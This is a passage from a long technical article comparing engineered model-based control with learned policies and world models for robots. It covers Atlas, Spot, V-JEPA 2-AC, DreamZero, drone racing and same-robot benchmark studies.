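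In the planner's own model, over about 1,000 goals for each system, the bucket ended up 2 millimetres from its goal on average. Without the force limits, the error was four times as large. The cube ended up 2.2 millimetres and 0.6° off. In 50 trials with each system on real hardware, the average errors were 13 millimetres and 1.4° for the bucket, and 18 millimetres (nearly a third of the cube's width) and 15° for the cube. The solver was almost exact within the model, so most of the remaining error came from differences between the model and the real world, and faster solvers alone would not remove it.

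The explicit model helped the researchers investigate failures. The model lets a sliding finger push an object across a small gap, which makes contact easy to solve, and they suspected that this simplification caused real fingers to lose contact. They added a step that regularly draws the robot back to the object, and large errors became rarer. But they still saw some losses of contact they could not explain.

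For the cube, the software also built a reusable network of grips and moves in under 10 minutes on a laptop. A cube has 24 orientations that look the same, so five grips and three basic turns were enough to cover them. The real hand made 150 moves in a row before it overheated. The researchers had given the software the cube's shape, mass and friction, and put lights inside the cube so that motion-capture cameras could track it.

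In *Approximately Optimal Global Planning for Contact-Rich SE(2) Manipulation*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid searching through contact modes by dividing up the object's possible poses. In their task, two arms, each with three active joints, move a cylinder across a plane, using any part of the arms. Software first computes regions in which the arms can move the cylinder from any pose to any other, starting from one grasp. Where regions overlap, the arms can let go and take hold again. A plan is a route through these regions, so the main search involves the cylinder's three coordinates rather than the nine coordinates of the cylinder and arms together.

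The planner found a workable plan for 91% of 250 random tasks, each in under a minute, though this figure doesn't measure whether the arms completed the movements. The motion cost was 61% lower than with a leading tree-search planner, mostly because the movements were shorter. Most plans ran reliably on real arms, but some had trouble when the arms changed their grip.

Liu and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning can need years of simulated time, whereas software can build their graph in a few hours. That comparison overstates the time saved, because simulations can run much faster than real time, as when ANYmal completed 34 days of simulated practice in 20 minutes.

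### Spot handles tyres with learned legs

The RAI Institute has used MPC to plan contact through simulated trial and error instead of a gradient-based solver. Its researchers had Spot, the four-legged robot, set tyres upright, drag them and stack them. The controller runs the physics simulator MuJoCo on 32 processor threads to simulate different action sequences several seconds into the future. It chooses the sequence with the best result, and the robot starts to carry it out while the controller repeats the search from newly measured positions.

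MuJoCo simulates momentum, so Spot can use the tyre's motion to help raise it. The tyre weighed 15 kilograms, although Spot's arm can lift at most 11 and hold only 5 continuously. Setting a tyre upright took 5.9 seconds on average and 3.7 at best. Nobody specified the contacts in advance, and the robot uses its arm, front legs, body or a combination of them, depending on how the tyre lies.

The search sets the body's velocity and posture and the movements of the arm and legs. A locomotion policy trained by reinforcement learning then carries out these commands through the motors while keeping Spot balanced. Control of the legs is therefore learned, while the software plans the tyre's motion with an explicit model. This reverses the division in the 2025 Atlas, where engineers wrote the balance controller and a network determined how the robot handled objects.

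The learned layer makes the search much smaller. *Generative Models From and For Sampling-Based MPC* (2025) uses the same arrangement to make Spot push objects. The robot has 19 joints, but the planner chooses only nine numbers, three for the torso and six for the arm. With three candidate values for each, nine numbers give about 20,000 combinations, while 19 would give about 1.2 billion. The planner tries only a sample of the possible combinations, and a given number of samples covers a smaller space better.

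*Sumo* (2026) extends the approach to the G1 humanoid. The G1's walking policy had not been trained to handle objects, so the researchers replaced its arm commands with the planner's, and this worked. A planner can therefore use a general walking policy for some tasks without new training.

The RAI Institute still used a learned policy to roll the tyre, because the friction and contact are difficult to model accurately. The policy trained for about 24 hours on one graphics card with varied masses, frictions and shapes. The robot and the tyre were the same as in the stacking task, so whether an object is easy to model depends on what the robot has to do with it.

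For all these tasks, cameras around the room tracked the tyre, and the computing took place off the robot. The system also adapted only modestly to tyres of different sizes. A learned policy may also need outside tracking. In *SOMA* (2026), a small four-legged robot pushes stacks of objects with a learned policy, and eight motion-capture cameras supply the positions of the robot and the bottom object 240 times a second. However, the 2025 Atlas policy worked from the robot's own cameras, which is a practical advantage of learning from images.

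### Fixtures in factories

Factories have long dealt with the modelling problem by arranging the surroundings to fit the model. A fixture is a clamp or shaped holder that keeps each part in the same place, so a robot arm can repeat a programmed motion without finding the part first. The fixture also stops the part from sliding, which removes many possible contact modes.

Cui and Trinkle (2021), in *Toward next-generation learned robot manipulation*, write that engineers can program robots by hand to do certain tasks well in controlled environments. But in homes, the objects, layout and lighting vary. Even humidity can change the friction between a hand and an object. Factory robots show that engineered manipulation can work despite contact, provided that someone has limited what can vary.

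A fixture usually suits only one part or a small family of parts, so a new product may need a new fixture. This cost is easy to justify for 100,000 identical car parts, but not for a sink of assorted dishes. Homes have some helpful arrangements, such as dishwasher racks with evenly spaced slots, but the robot still has to find each plate and bring it to a slot.

### Cloth, food and unknown objects

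The contact planners above work with rigid objects whose shape is known. Liu and colleagues' method also depends on the cylinder having only three coordinates. Dividing each coordinate into 20 intervals would give the software 8,000 cells to check. An object that can move and turn freely in space has six coordinates, which would give 64 million cells. A cloth described by 100 points has 300 coordinates, which would give 20³⁰⁰ cells. Better solvers can avoid a full grid, but cloth still needs a much more compact description, and it's unclear which details an engineer could leave out.

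Food can change during the task. Cutting a carrot turns one object into two, and the juice may change the friction. But an explicit model doesn't have to track every piece. Suh and Tedrake's carrot model predicted images instead, using parameters fitted to recorded pushes.

An unfamiliar rigid object is less of a problem. A robot could estimate its shape with cameras and its weight by lifting it, then use the same planner as before. But in Suh and colleagues' hardware trials, the cube ended up 15° off even though the software had its shape, mass and friction, and errors in the robot's estimates would probably make the result less accurate still.

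Cui and Trinkle argue that a learned controller can handle contact implicitly, but that variation remains a challenge outside the robot's training conditions. A learned policy may not have been trained on anything relevant to a new object, just as an engineer may have no model of it.

Better models of physics, including contact, can also help learned policies. The Robot Locomotion Group, Tedrake's laboratory at MIT, used simulated and real demonstrations to train camera-based policies to push an object. It tested more than 40 policies in over 800 trials on real hardware. Simulated demonstrations greatly improved performance, especially when real ones were scarce. The results suggest that accurate physics may matter more than realistic images for pushing.

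### The plank and the fridge

Both of Atlas's heavy lifts required a physical description of the load. In 2023 the controller used a model of the plank while the robot was carrying it. In 2026 the engineers instead put the fridge's properties into the training simulation.

| | Plank, 2023 | Fridge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the load | A model of the object in the controller | A range of weights and other properties in simulation |
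| Guide for the motion | Reference motions | An animation of the lift |
| Adjustment to the weight | Can begin before the lift | Relies on body sensors during the lift |
| Change to a different weight | New value in the model | No change within the range the policy tolerates |

The published evidence of tolerance is stronger for the fridge policy. In Rodriguez and colleagues' tests, the robot lifted a fridge over 40% heavier than any it had trained on. The policy may also have learned to make the robot lean back by a typical amount before taking the weight, but it can't adjust to a particular fridge until the robot touches it.

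Boston Dynamics describes no test in which the 2023 controller had the wrong weight for an object. If the modelled weight were 7.5 kilograms and the plank weighed 10, the missing 2.5 kilograms would act as a disturbance, which feedback might well correct. But if the plank weighed 30 kilograms, the missing weight would be 22.5 kilograms, three times the modelled weight.

The 2023 controller was more flexible in another way. Atlas also jogged over boxes while carrying a 15.9-kilogram curl bar, and engineers could combine an existing jump with a new path for the tool bag. The fridge policy had to be trained for its particular manoeuvre, although Financial News (2026) reports that the real robot could perform it within a few weeks. The two demonstrations used different generations of Atlas, so they don't show which method would carry more on the same robot.

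Whether it is easier to provide an exact weight or a range of plausible weights depends on the load. If a crate has its weight on the label, a controller like the one from 2023 can use that number before the lift. For a fridge with unknown contents, a range is easier to supply.

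## The case for learning a model of the world and planning with it

Atlas's engineers described the plank and the fridge by hand. Supporters of learned world models agree that a robot should predict how objects will respond to its actions, but they want a network to learn this from recordings. Suh and Tedrake's carrot controller already used learned predictions on a small scale, from a linear model fitted to recorded pushes. Newer systems use large neural networks and cover many objects and tasks.

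### Training a predictor on video

To build V-JEPA 2-AC, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) first trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. An encoder is a network that turns an image into features, which are lists of numbers describing each part of the picture. The training software hides patches of each clip, and the network has to predict their features from the visible patches. Because the network doesn't have to predict pixels, its features can leave out unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

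Internet video shows how things move but contains no robot commands. The researchers therefore froze the encoder and trained a second network, the predictor, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a teleoperated robot arm. For each frame, the predictor receives the image features, seven numbers for the gripper's position, orientation and opening, and the change in those seven numbers before the next frame, which serves as the action. It predicts the next frame's features. Training reduces the sum of two errors:

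one-step error = average of |predicted features − actual features of the next frame|

two-step error = the same difference two frames ahead, where the second prediction starts from the first

The two-step error prepares the predictor for planning, when it has to use its own predictions as input. The recordings needed no labels for the task or its outcome. They included failed attempts, which would be poor examples for a policy to copy but still show the effects of the robot's actions.

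### Planning towards a picture

To give the robot a task, a person supplies an image of the desired result. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

cost(actions) = |predicted features after the actions − features of the goal image|

The planner uses the cross-entropy method, which samples actions at random, keeps the best ones and samples again around them. Suppose the gripper should move 8 centimetres to the right, and the first samples are moves of −4, 0, 3, 6 and 12 centimetres. An accurate model would predict that these end 12, 8, 5, 2 and 4 centimetres from the goal. The planner keeps the best two, 6 and 12, and draws the next samples around their average, 9, with a smaller spread. After several rounds, the arm carries out the first action of the resulting plan, the camera takes a new image, and the planner starts again.

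This is the MPC loop, with a learned predictor in place of the equations of motion and image features in place of a measured state. With V-JEPA 2-AC, the planner tested 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, which took 16 seconds per action, or about 2 milliseconds per prediction. Assran and colleagues also tried the same planner with Cosmos, a model that generates video, and it took 4 minutes per action with a tenth as many samples. Moving an object took up to 18 actions, so planning alone could take about 5 minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and 72 minutes with Cosmos.

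The researchers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with 10 trials of each task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, an imitation-learning policy that also accepts goal images:

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
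| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The planner did well with little robot data, while Octo had learned from over a million robot recordings. But the two systems differ in much more than planning, and people helped the planner. For picking and placing, they gave it two intermediate images as well as the final one. They also tried several camera positions until one worked, because the model has to infer from the picture which way the arm will move.

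*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a successor from Meta, needs only the final image. The researchers trained its predictors, which had up to 8 billion parameters, on 15,022 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, larger models succeeded more often at grasping, lifting and placing objects. Models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping, while smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. Prediction error also fell as computing power increased, along a curve that the researchers could extend to larger models, so a laboratory can estimate how much a larger model would help before paying to train it.

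### Predicting the video and the actions together

Many of the leading robot results of 2026 come from world action models, which predict a video of the future together with the actions that would produce it. Most of them don't search through alternatives. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe the calculation behind their model, DreamZero, as a product of two probabilities:

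p(video, actions | past) = p(video | past) × p(actions | past and video)

The first factor predicts what the camera will see if the task goes well, and the second finds the movements that fit the predicted video. DreamZero starts from a 14-billion-parameter video generator, so it has learned from internet video how objects move. The researchers then trained it on about 500 hours of varied work by a two-armed robot in homes, shops and offices.

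DreamZero was compared with vision-language-action (VLA) models, which are policies built on networks trained mostly on still images and text. In new places with new objects, DreamZero completed an average of 62.2% of the steps of familiar tasks, against 27.4% for the best VLA. On tasks missing from its training data, such as untying shoelaces, it reached 39.5%, against 16.3% for the best VLA. These scores give credit for partly finished tasks. In a separate test of new tasks on a single arm, DreamZero averaged 49% progress but finished only 22.5% of attempts, while the two VLAs finished 12.5% and 7.5%.

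In most of DreamZero's failures, the model predicted a wrong video and the robot followed it accurately. Engineers can therefore watch the video to see what went wrong, much as they can inspect the forecast of a hand-written model.

*Cosmos Policy* (2026), from NVIDIA and Stanford, adds a search. One network proposes several action chunks, predicts the camera images that would follow each, and estimates how likely each result is to lead to success. The robot then carries out the chunk with the best estimate. On two difficult real tasks, planning gave a 12.5% higher completion rate than the same policy without it. Demonstrations were not enough to train the planner, because they show almost only successes and a planner also has to recognise bad actions. The team therefore had to run the policy on the robot and train on its failures too.

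*Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports that a later world action model, after extra training on videos of manipulation, had a success rate 18.5 points above the strongest competitor's on real two-armed tasks without task-specific training. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) reports that another world action model took second place in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest in simulated household tasks. The video company Runway has released a world action model with open weights, *Praxis-1*.

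### Errors that grow with the horizon

A planner that looks several steps ahead feeds each prediction into the next, so mistakes accumulate. Suppose the model misplaces a cup by 1 centimetre at each step and the existing error grows by 20%, because a gripper that is slightly off pushes the cup in a slightly wrong direction:

next error = 1.2 × current error + 1 cm

The error is 1 centimetre after one step, 7.4 after five and 26 after ten. Planning further ahead also enlarges the search, since with ten choices per step there are 100,000 possible sequences of five steps.

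Training on longer chains of predictions reduces the problem, and RoboJEPA extends V-JEPA 2-AC's two-step method in this way. DreamZero also replaces its predicted frames with real ones after each chunk of actions, so errors don't carry over to the next. But real frames arrive only after the robot has moved, so they can't correct the later steps of a plan while the robot is still choosing it. This matters if the plan includes an irreversible action, such as letting go of a glass.

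### Plans that exploit the model's mistakes

A planner looks for the plan with the best predicted score, and a plan can have a good predicted score because it is good or because the model is wrong about it. Suppose the model wrongly gives 1% of bad plans a near-perfect score. A search through 10 bad plans has about a 10% chance of including at least one of these, and a search through 300 has about a 95% chance.

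Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured this effect by carrying out the current plan in a simulator after every round of the search. In a task that requires moving through a door between two rooms, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the current plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. This was partly because some recorded positions in the data didn't match the images, but the problem was not limited to this task. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

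The search had chosen the bad plans because the model predicted good results from them, so its predictions did not help identify those plans. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the movement between two successive predicted states. The planner penalises a plan when this estimate differs from the planned movement, for example when the plan tells the gripper to move 10 centimetres but the predicted states fit a movement of 2. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time in their tests.

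The measure of distance to the goal can also mislead a planner. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which organises its predictions around objects, reached 86.1% success in robot-arm planning, compared with 35.2% for a newer version of V-JEPA 2. Prediction errors did not fully explain the difference. Even with features from real images, the V-JEPA 2 model's distance measure was a poorer guide to how far the gripper was from its goal. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, adds that frequent replanning can hide bad scoring, because the robot gets many chances to correct itself.

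### Force and contact

A camera shows that fingers are touching a cup but barely shows how hard they press, so a model trained on video has little information about force. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) compared two planners, one whose model had also learned from touch data and one that used only video features. The task was to lift an object at least 10 centimetres without pressing harder than 8 newtons. The touch-trained planner succeeded in 43 of 50 scenes and the video-only planner in 27. In one scene, the touch-trained planner completed the task with a peak force of 5.7 newtons, while the video-only planner pressed with 8.9 newtons and still didn't lift the object high enough.

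Learned models can also represent materials that engineers struggle to describe. In *Hybrid Particle-Voxel Dynamics for Multimodal 3D World Simulation*, Wang, Chou and colleagues present a model that predicts cloth and other objects in three dimensions, can include touch signals and runs at more than 50 frames per second. They warn users of their online demonstration that "the cloth will look strange" if the arms go somewhere the training data never covered.

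### Planning too slowly for balance

For a humanoid, 16 seconds per action is far too slow. The balance error of the pendulum in the earlier examples doubles every 0.21 seconds, so it would double 76 times before the next command. The first version of DreamZero needed 5.7 seconds per chunk. Faster chips, reuse of earlier calculations and fewer denoising steps cut this to 0.15 seconds, during which the pendulum's error would grow by about 64%. The robot also keeps moving while the network computes the next chunk.

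Planners that search are getting faster too. *Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports planning 2.41 times as fast as a competing method, with 96.5% average success on four simulated tasks. On a new test that requires plans to meet deadlines, the planner succeeded 87.67% of the time.

*ZimaBlue* (2026) argues that predicting a scene and correcting the motors naturally happen at different speeds. A humanoid could therefore use a world model to decide how to move a plate and leave balance to a fast whole-body controller, as Atlas did with its imitation-learning policy in 2025. *GlanceWAM* (2026) also separates the speeds within the policy, generating predicted images only occasionally and in the background so that the robot doesn't have to wait for them.

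### Brooks's case against internal models

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought robots should do without such models. "The world is its own best model", he argued in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), because it is always up to date and contains every detail. According to CogSci Summaries, he therefore held that a robot should keep sensing its surroundings and react in time, instead of maintaining a description that may be wrong. His six-legged robot Genghis walked without a central controller. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he attributed the field's habits partly to the design of computers, which had shaped how researchers pictured thought.

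Brooks was right that a stored description goes out of date, and the planners above allow for this by taking a new image after every action or chunk of actions. But a robot can observe only what is happening now. Without a model, it would have to push a plate to find out whether the plate would fall off the counter.

His main target also differed from today's networks, and he complained that critics took him to oppose all representation. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical study of his work, quotes his description of traditional AI's goal, an objective model of separate entities that the software identifies and tracks over time. The features in V-JEPA 2-AC don't contain a list of such entities, so part of his objection doesn't apply to them.

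The closest current equivalent of Brooks's position is a policy that maps fresh images to actions without explicit prediction, such as the one on the 2025 Atlas. That policy still committed the robot to 0.8 seconds of movement at a time, and Chi and colleagues had shown for simple systems that copying such movements well requires an implicit model. The practical question is therefore whether explicit prediction adds anything.

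### The same robot with and without prediction

Comparing DreamZero with a VLA can't isolate the effect of prediction, because the networks and their earlier training also differ. A fair test would use the same network, demonstrations and robot, and change only the prediction.

*Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. It compared four versions of a system, all starting from the same video generator. Two generated future video before or while choosing actions. A third learned to predict video during training but did not generate it when acting, and a fourth trained only on actions. On simulated two-armed tasks, the two that generated video succeeded 90.6% and 91.3% of the time, the third 91.8%, and the actions-only version 83.8%. When a real robot folded towels, the actions-only version succeeded in 10% of trials, far below the others. Yuan and colleagues concluded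 that prediction mainly helps during training. The test may understate the value of prediction, because even the actions-only version started from a trained video generator.

Their tests used conditions similar to the training data. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison and then changed the conditions. Both versions learned to predict video, but only one used information about the future when choosing actions:

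| Simulated test | With future information | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Changed camera, lighting, layout and so on | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Only 10 demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% |
| New tasks, no examples | 6.3% | 2.1% |
| New tasks, video examples without recorded actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

Zhou and colleagues found that almost all of the gain from video generation came from the first of the generator's ten denoising passes, when the future frames were still pure noise. The network's internal activations already held the useful information. A policy built on this finding took 75 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 287 for full video generation and 62 for a policy without future information. *iWAM* (2026) uses a similar shortcut.

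On a real two-armed robot, the shortcut policy and the version without future information did about equally well in familiar conditions. When the lighting, background or layout changed, the shortcut policy succeeded 69.2% of the time, compared with 25.2% for the version without future information. This is good evidence that prediction helps when conditions change, at least for networks trained on little robot data.

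A policy can also get some of that robustness from broad robot experience. In the simulated test with changed conditions, π0.5, a VLA trained on a large amount of robot data, scored 84.4%, ahead of the shortcut policy's 79.5%. It also beat all of Yuan and colleagues' versions at folding towels. But on new tasks π0.5 scored only 9.4%, while the shortcut policy scored 73.6% after training on videos of those tasks. Zhou and colleagues used a 5-billion-parameter video model without large-scale robot training, and leave open whether prediction would help as much with a larger model or more robot data.

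## On the same robot, does learned control beat engineered control?

The four views first disagree about the robot's own body. If people used learning only because the surroundings are hard to model, engineered controllers should perform about as well as learned ones in tasks that involve little more than the robot and a flat floor or empty air. Comparisons on the same robot test this. Both kinds of controller can handle ordinary movement, and learned ones tend to do better when a robot works close to its motors' limits or has to react suddenly. But in several of the comparisons where the learned controller did better, nobody had tuned the engineered one as carefully.

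### A simulated Go1 walking in a straight line

Akki and Chen (2025), in *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control*, simulated the Unitree Go1, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, walking on flat ground at 0.5 metres per second. They tested a policy trained by RL and MPC separately. With each controller, they pushed the robot increasingly hard in each direction until a part other than its feet touched the ground.

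| Measure | RL | MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Force at failure, pushed forwards | 520 N | 260 N |
| Force at failure, pushed backwards | 950 N | 330 N |
| Force at failure, pushed to either side | 210 and 250 N | 290 and 340 N |
| Cost of transport | 1.77 | 2.99 |

The cost of transport is the energy used divided by the product of weight and distance. For this robot, it corresponds to about 208 joules per metre with RL and 352 with MPC.

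Akki and Chen also pushed both versions with a force of 150 newtons for 0.2 seconds, enough to change the speed of a free 12-kilogram body by 2.5 metres per second. The learned controller settled 0.25 seconds sooner than MPC after a forward push and 0.33 seconds sooner after a sideways one, but took 0.3 seconds longer after a backward one. Once the robot's body had hit the ground, MPC could get it walking again, while the learned controller struggled to. The researchers attribute this to the learned controller's heavy reliance on particular joints, whereas MPC spread the effort over all of them.

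On slippery and uneven ground, the learned controller covered less distance and had trouble keeping its speed. The researchers did not report the same test for MPC, so we can't tell which method copes better. The policy had trained only on flat ground and for only a million steps, compared with 147 million for the ANYmal policy that climbed real stairs. This limited training is probably more to blame for its poor performance on new terrain than RL itself.

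The MPC version had a different handicap, a very simple search. It used predictive sampling, which tries out random plans in a simulator, as Spot's tyre planner did. Its model was about as good as a model can be, because the planner and the test both used MuJoCo. *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (Keshavarz, Ramirez-Serrano and Khadiv, 2025) shows how much the search matters. It compares a standard sampling method on a simulated Go1 with one that spends the same 30 samples in three rounds, each concentrated around the best results so far. With the second method, the robot climbed a flight of stairs in 30 seconds instead of 53 and got onto a 45-centimetre box, which it failed to do with the standard method. A policy that beats one form of MPC may therefore lose to another.

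### Spot at 5.2 metres per second

*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the RAI Institute, reports a learned policy that ran a real Boston Dynamics Spot at a sustained 5.2 metres per second on an outdoor track, with all four feet leaving the ground at times. Spot's default controller has a top speed of 1.6 metres per second.

Spot's 1.6 m/s top speed is a product specification, and nobody tried to make an engineered controller run as fast as possible. A commercial robot has to be dependable on customers' sites, so its top speed may be set well below what its control method could reach. Boston Dynamics had also already begun adding RL to Spot's software. The threefold gap shows that Spot's motors and legs could move it much faster than the product specification, but it is weak evidence that only learning could have reached the higher speed.

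Comparing two learned policies is more informative. An earlier policy reached only 3.7 metres per second, because the real motors delivered less torque than the simulated ones and the legs swung forward more slowly. Miller and colleagues then adjusted eight numbers in the simulator, two for joint friction and six for how the available torque falls as a joint speeds up. Software searched for values that made the simulated joint positions, joint velocities and policy outputs resemble recordings from the real robot. It compared the overall distributions of the simulated and recorded data instead of matching them moment by moment, so the simulation did not have to start from exactly the same state as Spot.

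After retraining with the new values and only minor changes to the reward weights, the policy reached 5.2 metres per second, 3.6 above the specification. This second round, in which the main change was a better model of Spot's body, contributed 1.5 of that lead. As with ANYmal, the learned policy depended on an accurate model of the joints and motors.

### Walking with a single linear model

Slow walking needs a much cruder model. MPC for legged robots usually updates its approximation of the physics as the robot moves. Bishop, Alvarez-Padilla and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Linear Models for Whole-Body Model-Predictive Control*, calculated one linear approximation around a standing pose and used it throughout:

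next state = A × state + B × action + constant

A and B are fixed tables of numbers, so the model is linear. The turning force of gravity on a leg, for example, depends on the sine of the leg's angle from vertical, but a linear model uses the angle itself. The resulting error is 0.5% at 10° and 21% at 60°. Even so, a four-legged Unitree Go2 stepped onto a 24-centimetre box with its lower-leg joints bent up to 60° away from the standing pose. Its reference motion only showed it stepping in place, but the optimiser worked out the footsteps it needed to walk back to a goal from as far as 1.7 metres away.

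The researchers then tried the method on Nadia, a hydraulic humanoid with 21-kilogram legs and knee linkages that the model represents inaccurately. Nadia completed all 12 forward-walking trials, each eight steps long, at up to 0.17 metres per second.

The fixed model also saves computing time. The solver uses a large matrix in each cycle, and preparing this matrix by factorising it takes 5.9 milliseconds for Nadia. Because the model never changes, the computer can do this once in advance and reuse the result, which takes 0.1 milliseconds each time. The controller ran 333 times a second, which leaves 3 milliseconds per cycle, enough for twenty passes of the solver but too little for a new factorisation.

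Engineers still had to set in advance when each foot would be on the ground. Under large or sustained pushes, no plan met all the solver's constraints, and the controller failed. Bishop and colleagues did not test a learned controller for comparison. At 0.17 metres per second, Nadia would need almost ten minutes to cover 100 metres. But the experiments show that basic walking does not require a neural network's ability to handle complicated dynamics.

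### Why a learned drone outflew optimal control in 2023

Drone racing removes most of the difficulty of modelling a robot's surroundings, because the gates stand still, their positions are known, and a good flight touches nothing. Engineered control should therefore have had its best chance of winning here. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared three controllers on one track.

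In trajectory tracking, a computer spends hours calculating the fastest possible flight, including where the drone should be at every instant. MPC then minimises the squared distance from that timetable. Contouring control keeps a path but drops the timetable, and MPC trades progress along the path against distance from it. The RL policy has neither a path nor a timetable. At each step it receives

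reward = previous distance to the next gate − current distance − 0.01 × rate of rotation

with 10 points for finishing and −10 for a collision. A drone that moves from 10 metres to 9.7 metres from the gate's centre earns 0.3 points, less the small penalty for turning, whichever way it went.

All three methods started from the same simple model of the drone. The researchers tested them in a simulator based on that model, in one with more realistic aerodynamics, and on a real drone:

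| Average lap time and success rate | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| Realistic simulation | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Song and colleagues then asked whether RL had done better because it is a better optimiser or because it had a better objective. To test the first explanation, they trained an RL policy to follow the timetable with the same cost function as MPC. MPC followed the timetable more closely. To test the second, they trained one RL policy to follow the timetable and another to make progress through the gates, both without domain randomisation. Both flew well in the simple simulation, but only the gate-progress policy got through the realistic one. Both policies used the same learning method, so the difference came from the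 objective.

The reason is that engineers split the task into planning and tracking. The fastest possible flight uses all the available thrust, which leaves none for corrections. Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres per second and a weak battery puts it 0.05 seconds behind schedule. It is then 1 metre behind its planned position. If that position is already round the next corner, the tracking cost favours a short cut, possibly into the frame of the gate. The tracking cost has no term for gates, because the planner dealt with them earlier. The gate-progress policy loses a little reward for being late, but its best course is still through the gate.

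Engineers can make the planned trajectory safer by planning with less thrust than the drone has. In earlier research that did this, trajectory tracking succeeded every time on the real drone, at 6.12 seconds a lap. The learned policy was 0.77 seconds faster but failed in 15% of its runs, so RL's advantage on real hardware was smaller than the zero in the table suggests. On a more powerful drone, a policy completed all 15 of its laps and, after ten minutes of training, beat three champion pilots. Motion-capture cameras gave the policy nearly perfect information about the drone's position, which the pilots did not have.

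Later work supports the result. *Race to Recovery* (2026), a paper on learned racing, concludes from its review of the field that RL has overtaken MPC in racing and drifting. It also cites Swift, another drone with learned control, which beat champion pilots using only its onboard sensors. But the restriction to smooth objectives applies mainly to solvers that follow gradients, though Song and colleagues see it as a basic limit of optimal control. Sampling-based MPC, the kind used on the simulated Go1, can score a plan by almost any rule, including progress through gates. It would still plan only a short way ahead, whereas RL can take the whole lap into account during training.

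### When both controllers get the same tuning

Researchers who develop a learned controller often compare it with an engineered one that they did not develop. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, examined earlier comparisons on drones and found three advantages that often only the reinforcement learning policy had. Training had optimised the policy for the score used in the test, while a person had set the engineered controller's gains by hand. The policy had sometimes trained on the test manoeuvres, while the gains had been tuned on hovering. Some policies also received the upcoming part of the flight path, which the engineered controller was designed to use but did not get.

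The researchers removed all three differences. Their engineered controller consists of nested PD loops for position and orientation, with eight gains to set. Software tuned these gains using the same reward, flight paths and path preview as the RL policy. They then compared the two controllers in simulation, on a plain drone and on one carrying a rigid arm. On the plain drone, RL scored 14.2 out of a maximum of 15 and the engineered controller scored 13.4. With the arm, the engineered controller scored 13.8 and RL scored 13.6. Both gaps are small compared with the variation between trials.

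After a disturbance, the policy returned towards the path faster than the engineered controller, but it kept a small permanent error, while the engineered controller's error shrank to zero. The policy's speed made a large difference when the drone had little time to catch a ball with its arm. With 1.53 seconds to get into position, the policy caught every ball and the engineered controller caught 49%. With 1.99 seconds, the policy caught 99% and the engineered controller 97%.

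Errors in the model also affected the two controllers differently. When Kunapuli and colleagues varied the drone's mass, inertia and thrust, the learned policy lost less performance than the engineered controller, whose eight gains leave little room to compensate for a wrong mass. But when they trained a policy in a simulator without motor lag or thrust limits and then added both, its score fell to 2.9, compared with 13.1 for a policy trained with these effects. The engineered controller scored between 12.6 and 12.7 whether or not its tuning had included them. Learned control can take advantage of a good simulator, which is also why it can fail badly when the simulator leaves out something important.

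MPC's performance also depends on who tunes it. *A Modular Residual Learning Framework to Enhance Model-Based Approach for Robust Locomotion* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) changed the weights in the cost function of a standard MPC for the Go1 and found that the controller's success at simple walking varied a great deal. Two careful groups could therefore report quite different results for MPC on the same robot.

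The computing that each method needs is just as hard to compare. The policy in Kunapuli and colleagues' study took 200 million simulated steps to train, or about 30 minutes on a graphics card, and then needed only a quick calculation for each command. MPC needs no training but has to solve a new problem every few milliseconds, and Bishop and colleagues used a desktop workstation to do it. The comparison therefore favours MPC if it counts only training time and RL if it counts only onboard computing. It also depends on how the policy is used, since a company can run one trained policy on thousands of identical robots but may have to train again if it fits a heavier arm.

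### Controllers that combine the two

Several groups have combined learned and engineered control. *DTC* (Deep Tracking Control), by Jenelten, He and colleagues (2023), uses an optimiser to calculate where a four-legged robot should put its feet and trains a policy to hit those spots. Pure reinforcement learning has trouble with stepping stones and gaps because a robot that moves at random almost never lands on a valid foothold, so it seldom earns a reward to learn from. In DTC, the optimiser supplies the footholds, and the policy adds the ability to recover from slips.

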